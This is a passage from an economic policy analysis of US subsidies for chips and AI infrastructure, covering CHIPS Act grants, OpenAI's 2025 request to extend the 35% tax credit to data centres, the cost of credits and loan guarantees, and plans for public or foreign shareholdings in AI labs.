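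| Intel | $7.9 billion | Delayed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030 |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | Delayed its first New York factory from 2028 to 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Delayed full production at its new Texas factory from 2024 to 2025 |

Companies based abroad could apply, but they had to spend the money in the United States. Every recipient had to make commitments to its workers and the local community. For 27 of the first 40 projects, the company agreed to share profits above a set threshold with the government. The Act bans companies from using its money to buy back their own shares, but Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* points out that the ban covers only CHIPS money. A company can still use a grant for a factory it had already budgeted for and spend the money it had set aside on a buyback.

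Some of the grant conditions changed under President Trump, who told Congress in March 2025 to "get rid of" the Act. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below 4% by promising to invest more, and Micron received an extra $275 million. Samsung's grant was still almost 13% of its planned investment. By April 2026 the Commerce Department had amended its agreements with 14 companies. Among other changes, it removed some childcare requirements and two profit-sharing deals. It also dropped Intel's remaining milestones when it exchanged the company's grants for shares.

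By then the department had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded in grants, but $7.9 billion of the money paid out went to Intel, mostly under the looser terms. The other companies had received only about 22% of their money. They had completed 24 milestones, all on time, and had 125 left. For these companies, the milestones have kept taxpayers from paying much for factories that don't exist yet. The Intel case shows how easily a later administration can give up that protection.

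### Whether the subsidies caused the factories

*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026) compares employment in counties that had a chip industry with employment in similar counties that didn't. It estimates that the Act created 15,000–16,000 jobs in the chip industry and another 15,000–30,000 in related work, including construction. It found mixed evidence on whether total employment or output rose in the affected counties, so some of the new jobs may have gone to people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

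Those gains are well short of the long-run forecast, but most of the factories aren't finished. The Peterson Institute, a think tank in Washington, expected 43,000 permanent jobs once the factories were running, each costing taxpayers about $185,000 a year. *Biden's big semiconductor law will ramp up US chip production* (Wiseman, 2025) reported that this is twice the average salary in the industry. A programme meant to secure the supply of chips could still be worth that price, but it would be an expensive way to create jobs.

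Brookings' *Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act* finds that employment and wages began to rise a year before the Act became law. It suggests that companies were hiring in anticipation of the money, because the Senate had passed an earlier version in June 2021. That is plausible, but a worldwide chip shortage in 2021 also gave companies a reason to hire. The paper's comparison with other high-tech counties can't fully separate the two effects.

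The companies' announcements are just as hard to interpret. Samsung announced its Texas factory in November 2021, nine months before the Act passed, and GlobalFoundries committed to a second factory in New York State even earlier. Both companies might have built these factories without a subsidy. But local media reported that GlobalFoundries was waiting for the Act before it submitted construction plans, and TSMC gave uncertainty about its award as one reason for delaying its second Arizona factory. A company that says it is waiting for a grant may need the money or may be bargaining for more.

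Customers seem to have mattered at least as much as subsidies. Intel had a large award but delayed its Ohio factory. It said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more buyers. TSMC moved its second factory forward because of demand for AI chips.

Officials could have tried harder to find out which projects needed help. GAO lists six selection criteria for the chip factory awards, and none of them is whether the company would have built without the money. Officials did consider expected profits and the tax credit when they set the size of a grant. The later competition for suppliers of materials and equipment included need as the last of its six criteria. A tax credit doesn't let officials choose projects or adjust amounts this way, because every qualifying company gets it at the same rate.

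### The awards of 2026

Seven of the nine projects the department added to its factory awards between August 2025 and mid-July 2026 will produce metals, magnets or other materials. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, received the most, with $277 million in grants and a $1.3 billion loan in return for shares and the right to buy more. Bosch received $225 million towards a factory in California for chips that manage electrical power.

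Research money has moved towards AI. The department cancelled $7.8 billion in awards from the $11 billion Congress had provided for chip research, and began investing in individual companies instead. In July 2026 it announced $874 million for seven companies working on AI computing. Electronics360's *Memory, optics, packaging* (2026) lists up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to develop optical links between chips, up to $245 million for Kepler Compute's memory technology and up to $140 million for Multibeam's equipment for connecting several chips in one package.

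Christopher Cytera of CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, welcomes this approach because it targets bottlenecks instead of funding every layer of the supply chain. He also notes that the seven awards are only letters of intent, so the companies may end up with less. Even the full $874 million is less than half a day's capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The money might help a new memory technology reach the market, but it won't noticeably change how much compute the labs can buy.

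### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI made its request in a letter dated 27 October 2025 from Christopher Lehane, its head of global affairs, to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Lehane (2025) asked the administration to work with Congress to extend the 35% credit to the wider chip supply chain, grid components such as transformers, AI server production, and AI data centres. He argued that this would lower the cost of capital and bring in private money.

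Lehane also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially where China was distorting the market. He named copper, aluminium, rare earths and the steel used in transformers, and said waits for critical equipment often exceeded two years. He proposed a national reserve of these raw materials and a target of adding 100 gigawatts of generating capacity a year. By his figures, the United States added 51 gigawatts in 2024, while China added 429.

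Some of these proposals would not have required a new law. Officials could have made loans under the Defense Production Act or through the Energy Department's loan office, if they had the funds. But Congress defined what qualifies for the tax credit, and extending it to data centres would probably require legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*.

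OpenAI would not have received most of the money directly. It rents its compute, so the credit for a data centre would go to the owner, and OpenAI would gain only if the owner charged less rent. Competition would force owners to pass the saving on if there were plenty of spare data centres, but in the tight market of 2026 they could probably have kept much of it.

### The dispute over a "backstop"

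The letter attracted little attention until OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview in early November that the federal government could "backstop" investment in data centres. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) quotes her as describing a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". After heavy criticism, Friar said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that she had meant the government and industry should each play their part.

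On 6 November Altman denied that OpenAI had or wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. The same day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that others would take the place of any that failed.

Altman's denial is consistent with the letter only if "guarantee" is read narrowly. Lehane had asked for guarantees for manufacturers, not for OpenAI. He had also asked for a tax credit for data centres, which in most circumstances would be a larger subsidy than a guarantee. Sacks's answer didn't settle that request either, because a bailout rescues a company that is about to fail, while a tax credit pays out even if the company is thriving.

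Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pressed the White House on all three kinds of support. In her letter of 18 November (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she asked whether officials had discussed a backstop with any AI company and whether the chip credit should go to companies like OpenAI. She suspected OpenAI of entangling itself with the economy so deeply that the government would have to rescue it. Warren was right that OpenAI had been asking for help for some time, since it had mentioned tax credits and loans in a letter in March. She also wrote that OpenAI wanted to use the Defense Production Act to support its data centres, but Lehane had suggested using the Act for the factories that supply them.

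### What has happened to the request

More than a year later, the credit still doesn't cover data centres, and Congress has been slow even to renew it for chips. The Senate Finance Committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* quotes the committee's Republican chair and its senior Democrat, who both want an extension but mention only semiconductors.

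The industry's request has also become narrower. Associations representing AI and cloud companies signed the May 2026 letter, but they asked to expand the credit to chip design and research, according to I-Connect007's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit*. They may still want a credit for data centres but have decided this was the wrong year to ask.

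Data centres had become unpopular by then, and several members of Congress were trying to reduce their existing tax breaks. The main federal tax break lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable income in the first year instead of over several years. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* calls for ending this first-year deduction. A bill that three House members introduced in September would "rein in tax giveaways" for data centres, according to Congressman Chris Pappas' *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers* (2026). In October a bipartisan group of House members began questioning credits for Meta's data centres (Wu, *Meta data center credits draw congressional scrutiny*, 2026).

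Opposition to a rescue has become more organised too. On 28 October 2026 two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, proposed a resolution against federal bailouts for AI companies and for banks that lose money on them. Failing companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy. The resolution is not binding (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). Casar wanted an early vote on it if the Democrats won the House, which they did a week later.

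Critics now use "bailout" for almost any kind of help. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) apply the word to a bill on building permits. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, Michel (2026) calls the existing chip credit a data centre subsidy and wants Congress to let it expire. That label is partly right, because cheaper chip factories may eventually lower the price of AI chips, but a credit paid to data centres would subsidise them far more directly.

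### What a credit or a guarantee would cost

A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion. A 35% credit would therefore cost the Treasury at most

0.35 × $38 billion = $13.3 billion.

The real figure would be a little lower, since land and perhaps some buildings wouldn't qualify. The credit for ten gigawatts, the amount OpenAI had promised to build with its partners, would cost up to $133 billion, more than two and a half times the Act's $52 billion for chips. OpenAI estimated that those ten gigawatts would cost $500 billion, which would raise the cost of the credit to $175 billion.

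Other companies would also claim the credit. Private AI investment in the United States was running at about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026, or roughly $260 billion a year. If all of it qualified, the credit would cost about $90 billion a year. The cost would continue after the construction boom ended, unless Congress excluded replacement servers.

A loan guarantee looks much cheaper. Suppose that the government guarantees a $38 billion loan, that the borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, and that selling the chips and buildings would recover half the money. The expected cost is

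0.10 × 0.50 × $38 billion = $1.9 billion.

The government would pay nothing if the borrower repaid the loan and $19 billion if the borrower defaulted. Federal accounting rules record roughly the expected cost, here $1.9 billion, when an agency makes the guarantee, so in the budget the guarantee would appear to cost about one-seventh as much as the credit.

Guaranteeing many data centres wouldn't spread the risk much, because they all depend on demand for AI and are likely to succeed or fail together. Ten such guarantees have an expected cost of $19 billion, and if the borrowers were unrelated businesses, one default in ten would be typical. But in a bad year for AI, all ten could default, leaving the government with a bill of $190 billion. It would then be selling used AI chips when demand for them was low, so it might recover much less than half.

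The borrower's gain depends on how much the guarantee lowers its interest rate. A cut of two percentage points on $38 billion would save $760 million a year. A large cloud company that can already borrow cheaply would save less. The guarantee is worth most to companies that lenders don't trust to repay, and taxpayers are also most likely to lose money on those companies.

### The price of an extra data centre

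None of these sums shows how much new capacity the public money would buy, because some of the subsidised data centres would exist anyway. If every project gets the same subsidy, then on average

cost per added project = subsidy per project ÷ chance that the project needed it.

Suppose the government subsidises ten data centres at $13.3 billion each, and eight of them would have been built anyway. It has spent $133 billion to gain two data centres, or $66.5 billion for each one.

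| Chance that a data centre needed the credit | Public cost per added data centre |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | $13.3 billion |
| 50% | $26.6 billion |
| 35% | $38 billion |
| 20% | $66.5 billion |
| 10% | $133 billion |

If there is a 35% chance that a data centre needed the 35% credit to be built, the credit costs as much per added data centre as building one outright. For any tax credit, when the chance that a project needed it is lower than the credit's rate, the government would spend less by paying for the extra projects in full, and it would also own them.

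The chance is probably well below 35% for data centres like OpenAI's. In the letter asking for the credit, Lehane said the company was on course to secure all ten gigawatts ahead of schedule. A year later there was still no credit, and Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reported that Friar had said construction would continue. The case for subsidising chip factories was stronger, because companies had spent thirty years building most of them abroad, while AI data centres were already going up in the United States.

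The formula leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. A subsidy can make a project larger or bring it forward even if the company would have built something without it, which makes the credit better value than it appears in the table. But while memory chips and gas turbines are scarce, a subsidised data centre may take them from an unsubsidised one, in which case the country gains nothing.

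Additionality would be higher if private finance became scarce, because many projects would then need public support. But lenders would be withdrawing because they expected defaults, so guarantees would also be riskier. A government that waited for a downturn would waste less money on projects that didn't need help, but would lose more on projects that failed.

### Factories, data centres and models

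In its request, OpenAI treats a data centre as the next link in a chain that starts with a chip factory. Both are large buildings full of expensive machines, both stay where they are built, and officials can check whether they are finished. So the milestone system could work for a data centre with few changes.

A chip factory can run for decades, and when it can no longer make the most advanced chips, it can still make simpler ones for cars and weapons. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress might consider further support for these older types of chip because their supply is important. AI servers, by contrast, need replacing every few years. They make up most of a data centre's cost, so if the credit were extended to data centres, most of it would go towards short-lived equipment.

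A trained model is even less like a factory, because a better one can replace it within months and a thief can copy it. If the United States subsidised a training run and another country stole the model, American taxpayers would have helped pay for a rival's AI. Nobody can steal a chip factory this way, because much of its value lies in its machines and the staff who know how to run them.

A subsidy for data centres falls between one for chip factories and one for training runs. If a model becomes obsolete, the same servers can train the next one, but the owner might instead use them only to answer customers' questions or recommend videos.

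Transformer factories are the closest match to chip factories on OpenAI's list. They last a long time, stay in the country, and make equipment the grid needs whether or not AI succeeds. A manufacturer might also hesitate to expand because it fears the AI boom will end before the new factory pays for itself. In that case, public money could fund a factory that wouldn't otherwise be built.

### The case for public money

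Economists usually justify subsidies by pointing to benefits that the investor can't charge for. Chip factories train workers who later move to other companies, and a secure supply of chips protects industries that never paid for the factory. AI infrastructure could have similar effects. Lehane cites an internal OpenAI analysis in which the first $1 trillion of investment adds more than 5% to GDP over three years. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that a subsidy is needed, because the companies investing would expect to collect much of the gain themselves, which is why they are already spending so much.

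Security is a better argument for government support. IFP argues that labs spend too little on protecting their models because they are racing each other, and any lab that paused to build defences against foreign intelligence services would fall behind. A theft would harm the whole country, but the lab considers mainly its own losses. IFP proposes "special compute zones" for clusters of at least five gigawatts, where the government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits. In return, companies would have to meet strict security requirements.

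This proposal would add more than a general tax credit, because the government would get security that the companies wouldn't otherwise provide. It also offers labs faster access to power, which is scarce and could be worth a great deal to them, whereas cheaper power would hardly change their budgets. But a lab with its own power supply could turn down the offer and keep its weak security. A law requiring the same protection from every frontier lab would cover that lab too, at little cost to taxpayers.

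IFP also worries that data centres will move abroad, particularly to Gulf states with cheap energy and large investment funds. A subsidy could then be useful even if it didn't increase total AI compute, because it would keep some of that compute within reach of American law and security agencies. But faster permits and power connections might achieve the same thing for less money.

### What the public should get in return

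The Brookings article compares AI infrastructure with nineteenth-century American railways. Under the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, Congress gave railway companies alternating blocks of public land beside their tracks and lent them money for 30 years at low interest. The land gained value when the trains arrived, so the subsidy grew as the railways succeeded. The companies then borrowed more from private investors against the same assets, and from 1864 those investors' claims ranked ahead of the government's.

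The government secured low railway rates for its own freight and passengers but did little to protect anyone else. Farmers in a town with only one line could pay twice as much per unit of weight for a short trip as shippers paid for a longer trip on a competitive route. Congress did not create a regulator and ban "undue or unreasonable preference" until 1887. Brookings concludes that if the public helps pay for AI infrastructure, the owners should have to offer it to everyone on fair and open terms.

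The comparison is useful, but Brookings takes it too far by describing computing capacity as something people can share without using it up. A chip that is training one company's model can't train another's at the same time, so an open access rule would have to specify who goes first when compute is scarce. Cloud companies also face more competition than railways in a small town did, although a startup that needs thousands of chips at short notice may have few real choices.

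The order of repayment matters more for AI than Brookings suggests. The guarantee example assumed that the government would recover half of a failed loan. If private lenders had the first claim on the chips, as the railways' bondholders did on the track, the government might lose nearly all of a $38 billion loan. Before guaranteeing any loan, officials would need to make sure that the government would be repaid before private lenders.

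Andrew Leahey, a law professor, proposes a longer list of conditions in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025). Companies would have to report their energy use and emissions, help pay for the grid, share revenue with local communities and return the subsidy if they didn't deliver the promised jobs. They would also have to disclose their state and local tax breaks. States that host OpenAI's data centres often exempt such projects from property tax for decades, so a federal credit might go to projects that local taxpayers had already subsidised.

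Disclosure would be the easiest of these to enforce, and it would help officials judge whether a project needed the money. A jobs target makes less sense, because data centres employ few people once they are running and a company could meet the target by hiring staff it didn't need. Profit sharing would fit better, because it would return some money to taxpayers from projects that turned out not to need help, and the CHIPS Act agreements already provide a model.

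Conditions like these are easier to attach to grants than to a tax credit. An official negotiating a grant can refuse to sign until the company agrees. With a credit, Congress has to write every condition into the tax code in advance, for companies as different as Microsoft and a new data centre builder. OpenAI asked for the credit first, which is sensible for a company because a credit pays out automatically, has no overall limit and leaves officials little to bargain over.

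## State shareholdings in AI companies

A government can acquire shares in an AI lab by buying them, accepting them as a gift or taking them as a tax. Only shares bought from the lab bring in money for training. If a government pays $10 billion for newly issued shares, the lab has another $10 billion to spend on chips. If the lab gives away $10 billion of shares or hands them over as a tax, it gets no cash, and its other shareholders own less of it. The lab also gets no cash when a government buys from an existing shareholder, because the seller keeps the money.

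The main American plans of 2026 rely on gifts or taxes, and would give the public part of the profits from AI without paying for any training. Only foreign governments, mostly in the Gulf, have put cash into American labs by buying shares.

### The Intel stake

Supporters of public stakes often point to Intel. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9% stake in the company for $8.9 billion, made up of about 433 million new shares at $20.47 each. The money all came from existing public funding, with about $5.7 billion from CHIPS Act grants that Intel hadn't yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. Intel had expected to get this money without giving up any shares.

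The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its factory business.

*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) reports that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, making the government's stake worth more than $40 billion. Other chip stocks had also risen sharply, so the gain doesn't show that officials are good at choosing companies. But taxpayers would have had no share of the gain if the government had left the money as a grant.

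The same $8.9 billion would buy much less at an AI lab. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At that valuation, $8.9 billion would buy about 0.6% of the company. It would cover roughly two months of OpenAI's planned compute spending for the year.

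### Gulf money in American labs

State funds from the Gulf have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI since 2024. MGX, the most active, is a company that Abu Dhabi set up to invest in AI. The labs usually announce only the total size of each funding round, so most of the funds' individual contributions are unknown.

| Buyer | Lab | Date | Sum | New cash for the lab? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
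| Company tied to Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | March 2024 | About $500 million | No |
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 | Part of a $6.6 billion round | Yes |
| MGX and the state funds of Qatar and Oman | xAI | December 2024 | Part of a $6 billion round | Yes |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025 | Part of a $13 billion round | Yes |
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2025 | Part of a $6.6 billion sale by staff | No |
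| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | Part of a $30 billion round | Yes |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI | February 2026 | $3 billion | Yes |
| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | Part of a $65 billion round | Yes |

Anthropic received no money from the March 2024 share purchase because the seller was the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in the lab in 2021. The shares carried no voting rights. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the estate's sales to institutions in 2024 at $884 million.

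Later rounds did pay for computing. GIC, a Singapore state fund, helped lead Anthropic's May round and lists MGX and Temasek, another Singapore state investor, among the significant investors (GIC, 2026). Anthropic's finance chief said the money would help the company stay at the research frontier. Foreign governments are therefore already paying for a small part of American frontier training, although outsiders cannot tell how much.

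Saudi Arabia's main state fund has also discussed investing in OpenAI. Muppidi's *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors* describes talks about OpenAI's $40 billion round, in which the fund, MGX and an Indian conglomerate might each have invested at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The talks don't show that the Saudi fund bought a stake.

None of the Gulf funds is known to have a seat on a lab's board, and ordinary shares would give them little control. An independent trust is to elect most of Anthropic's board, OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints its directors, and Elon Musk controls xAI through its parent company, SpaceX. The funds have more influence when a lab expects to need their money in its next funding round, because it then has a reason to keep them happy. Dario Amodei acknowledged this risk in a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked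 in July 2025. He said the company would seek purely financial investment from the Gulf, even though it would probably enrich dictators.

### OpenAI's offer of 5%

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a version of the idea, a "public wealth fund" that would hold shares in AI companies and pass the returns to citizens. Semafor reported that Altman had in mind a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, and Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children.

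The proposed size of the US government's stake in OpenAI, 5%, became public at the start of July. Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its stake would be worth $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI would donate the shares (The Next Web, 2026). At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, they would be worth $70 billion. If the government bought them at that price instead, OpenAI would receive more than its entire compute budget for 2026.

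The public's gain would be modest. Anthropic hoped its share sale would value it at more than $2 trillion, so 5% of both companies might be worth $170 billion, or about $500 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would give each person $25. Contributions from Google and Meta would raise the payment, but it would still be far smaller than the $1,000 Alaska paid each resident in 2025.

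President Trump liked the general idea of the public owning shares in AI companies. In early June he said the American public could become "a partner with the companies". The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* reported that the plan might include sending people dividends. Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred shares to cash payouts. But Trump didn't endorse a percentage or explain who would hold the shares.

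No fund existed by December 2026. In July none of the other labs had agreed to join, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) had described Anthropic as staying out. Anthropic's own policy work has supported wealth funds with stakes in AI, so it may object to this arrangement more than to the idea of such a fund. The safety accord that Trump signed with six companies on 29 September covers controls and audits, and Basu's account of it mentions no public stake. A month later, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, Hornstein expected public pension plans to profit from AI long before any of the wealth fund proposals was carried out.

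The law is one obstacle. The CHIPS Act gave officials a legal basis for the Intel deal, and Axios reported that a similar deal with the labs would probably need an act of Congress. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that an executive order can't create one.

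A narrower route may already exist, since the U.S. Treasury accepts large gifts of publicly traded shares for Trump Accounts. OpenAI couldn't use it yet because it has delayed its public share sale.

### Senator Sanders's 50% tax

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June, would give the public a much larger stake, with voting rights. AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, which would leave a public fund owning half of each company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue another 100 to the Treasury and so reduce its existing owners' stake to half.

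The tax would reach well beyond the labs, covering AI data centres, the chips and servers in them, advanced robots, and any company that develops or sells a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half of GPT-4's total. This breadth explains why *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates the fund at $7 trillion. A fund of that size implies companies worth $14 trillion, several times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic.

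Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose them from lists that congressional leaders supply, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and send directors to each company's board to promote goals such as public safety and worker welfare, even at the expense of profit.

The U.S. Senate text also requires a company to hand over half of every class of shares. This appears to include the special shares through which Anthropic's founders and trust control the company. With half of the votes, the commission could normally block a decision but not pass one alone, which fits Sanders's aim of letting the public "say no".

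The bill would bring the labs no cash, and it could make private cash harder to raise. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would owe the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a lab worth $1.4 trillion sells $30 billion of new shares after the tax has taken effect:

| Owner | Before the sale | After the sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public fund | $700 billion | $715 billion |
| Earlier private shareholders | $700 billion | $685 billion |
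| New investors | none | $30 billion |
| Whole company | $1,400 billion | $1,430 billion |

The fund gains $15 billion without paying anything, and the earlier private shareholders lose the same amount. They would gain overall only if the lab could turn each new dollar into more than two dollars of value. A lab that raises tens of billions of dollars a year for training would probably have to borrow more or train less.

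The bill gives Google and Meta 90 days to split their AI businesses from everything else, and the new AI companies couldn't have a non-AI business as an owner. Google DeepMind could no longer rely on the profits from search advertising and would have to raise money from outside investors under the same rule on new shares.

The promised payments could also take money away from training. Sanders's office estimates that a 5% yearly payout would give each American more than $1,000, or about $350 billion in total. The fund may not sell its shares, and Sanders said the money would come from dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Private shareholders would own the other half of the shares and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. That is about as much as Amazon, Google, Meta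 and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable.

The ban on sales also makes the fund unlike Norway's, which Sanders's office cites as a model. Norway puts its oil money into thousands of companies around the world so that the country depends less on oil. The American fund would stay invested in AI even if the commissioners thought the shares were overpriced.

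Another difference, according to DeHaven, is that Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources they already owned or controlled. Sanders would reply that AI is a public resource too, because companies built it from the writing, art and research of millions of people who received nothing in return. That is a reasonable argument for sharing the gains, but it could equally support an ordinary tax on profits, which wouldn't dilute any shareholder's stake when a lab raised money.

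The bill had one sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee in mid-August, according to BillTrack50. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Taking over a lab that fails

The most drastic plan would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies, but only if investors give up on them. Nathan Sanders and the security specialist Bruce Schneier proposed it in August 2026 in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They doubt that the labs can stay profitable, because a new model loses its value within months and Chinese competitors give similar ones away.

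Under their plan, Congress would oversee research at the former companies, much as it does at the national laboratories. Local or regional bodies would run the computers like water or electricity utilities, with regulated prices. Staff would earn civil service pay, and the government would stop paying for rival training runs. Unlike the wealth funds, this plan would make taxpayers responsible for the cost of training.

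Schneier and Sanders give no yearly cost, but a rough estimate is possible from the two labs' results for the third quarter of 2026, when their combined operating expenses were about $38.4 billion and their combined revenue was $27 billion. The yearly figures in the table are based on four times these amounts. The research-only versions are based on the earlier estimate of at least $30 billion a year for OpenAI's R&D compute, and on the assumption that R&D still takes 60% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending.

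| What the government runs | Yearly cost to taxpayers |
| --- | --- |
| Both labs, with current customers and prices | About $46 billion |
| Both labs, with all services free | About $154 billion |
| Two research programmes and no public service | About $54 billion for compute, plus staff |
| One research programme and no public service | Perhaps $30 billion for compute, plus staff |

Even the cheapest version would cost more than three times the budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Providing free services would cost the equivalent of more than three-quarters of all federal R&D spending, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion.

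These figures reflect prices during a boom. After a crash, chips would be cheaper to rent, but customers might also leave or pay less. Forecasts have been inaccurate even during the boom. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. The company's operating losses in the second and third quarters alone were $21 billion.

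The timing of a takeover would matter as much as the running costs. A government that bought Anthropic before it went bankrupt would inherit its contracts, including about $440 billion of commitments that the company can't cancel. In bankruptcy, a court could let the company abandon many of these commitments, and the cloud companies would have to claim their losses alongside other creditors. The government could then buy the models and equipment for much less, though many researchers might already have left.

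Pay is the weakest part of the plan, because Schneier and Sanders accept that people who want more than a civil service salary will leave. A crash would also reduce outside offers, but Google and Meta could still use their advertising profits to hire. The government might own models that soon became obsolete and lack the people who knew how to replace them.

Some readers of Schneier's blog objected that private buyers would acquire a failed lab's assets without taxpayer help. That seems likely for the chips and the best-known products. The case for public ownership would be stronger if the only serious bidder were another large AI company, or if nobody wanted to continue the safety research. In December 2026 the plan had no practical effect, because investors were still putting huge sums into both labs.

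### A regulator that owns shares

All of these plans except the Gulf purchases would create a conflict of interest by giving the US government a financial stake in companies it regulates. Six days before news of the 5% talks broke, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval, and he was also one of the officials who had discussed the stake with Altman. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI, a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the public fund more than $4 billion on paper.

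Senator Elizabeth Warren fears that a government with shares in AI companies would go easy on safety, according to Quartz. The government benefits from the companies' profits even without shares. The federal tax on company profits is 21%, so once a lab makes money, the Treasury has a larger interest in its earnings than a 5% stake would provide. A public fund would probably still create more pressure to approve a profitable release, because officials could follow its value daily and voters could receive payments linked to a company such as OpenAI, while future tax revenue is less visible to both.

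Senator Sanders tries to avoid this by telling the public directors to put safety ahead of profit. That protects them inside the company, but members of Congress would still hear from voters whose payments had fallen. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* warns of the opposite problem, that a government sharing in the profits would end up directing the whole industry. Sanders would consider some public direction a benefit.

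Non-voting shares under an independent manager would reduce both dangers. The manager could also sell the shares gradually and buy a mix of other investments, so that the fund would depend less on any one lab. The public would have a share of the profits but no say over the models, which makes this a poor substitute for regulation.

### Established labs and foreign customers

A government stake could also give the existing labs an advantage. David Sherman of io.net, a cloud company, told Axios that a stake would amount to a "government stamp of approval" for one AI company. Customers might assume that Washington would never let that company fail, and lenders might charge it less interest. Altman's plan to include every leading lab would make competition among them fairer, but a startup outside the group would still be at a disadvantage.

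Owning part of every lab also raises an antitrust problem. American Action Forum points out that US law generally stops one person from serving as a director of two competing companies, because the companies might compete less. Sanders's bill bans the commission from coordinating rivals, but its directors would pursue the same goals at each company. If they all voted for a slower release schedule, it would be hard to tell a safety policy from an agreement not to compete. Some people who worry about a race between the labs would welcome the slower releases.

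Foreign customers might trust the labs less. Quartz compares the problem to Huawei's, the equipment maker that Washington has long accused of being too close to the Chinese government. When Intel agreed to its own deal, it warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could hurt its business abroad, which brought in about three-quarters of its revenue.

A small US government stake in an AI lab would add little to the risk that foreign customers already face from US law. US export controls forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for most of June 2026, although the government owned none of its shares. A full takeover would add a larger risk, because a US agency would then run the service and could see what customers sent it.

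### Whether a stake is a rescue

Lichtenberg calls a public stake in companies with such heavy losses "a bailout in a blazer". The description is fair when the state buys the shares, because the company can use the cash to cover its losses. It doesn't fit when the company donates the shares or hands them over as a tax, because the state pays nothing for them and taxpayers have no money to lose.

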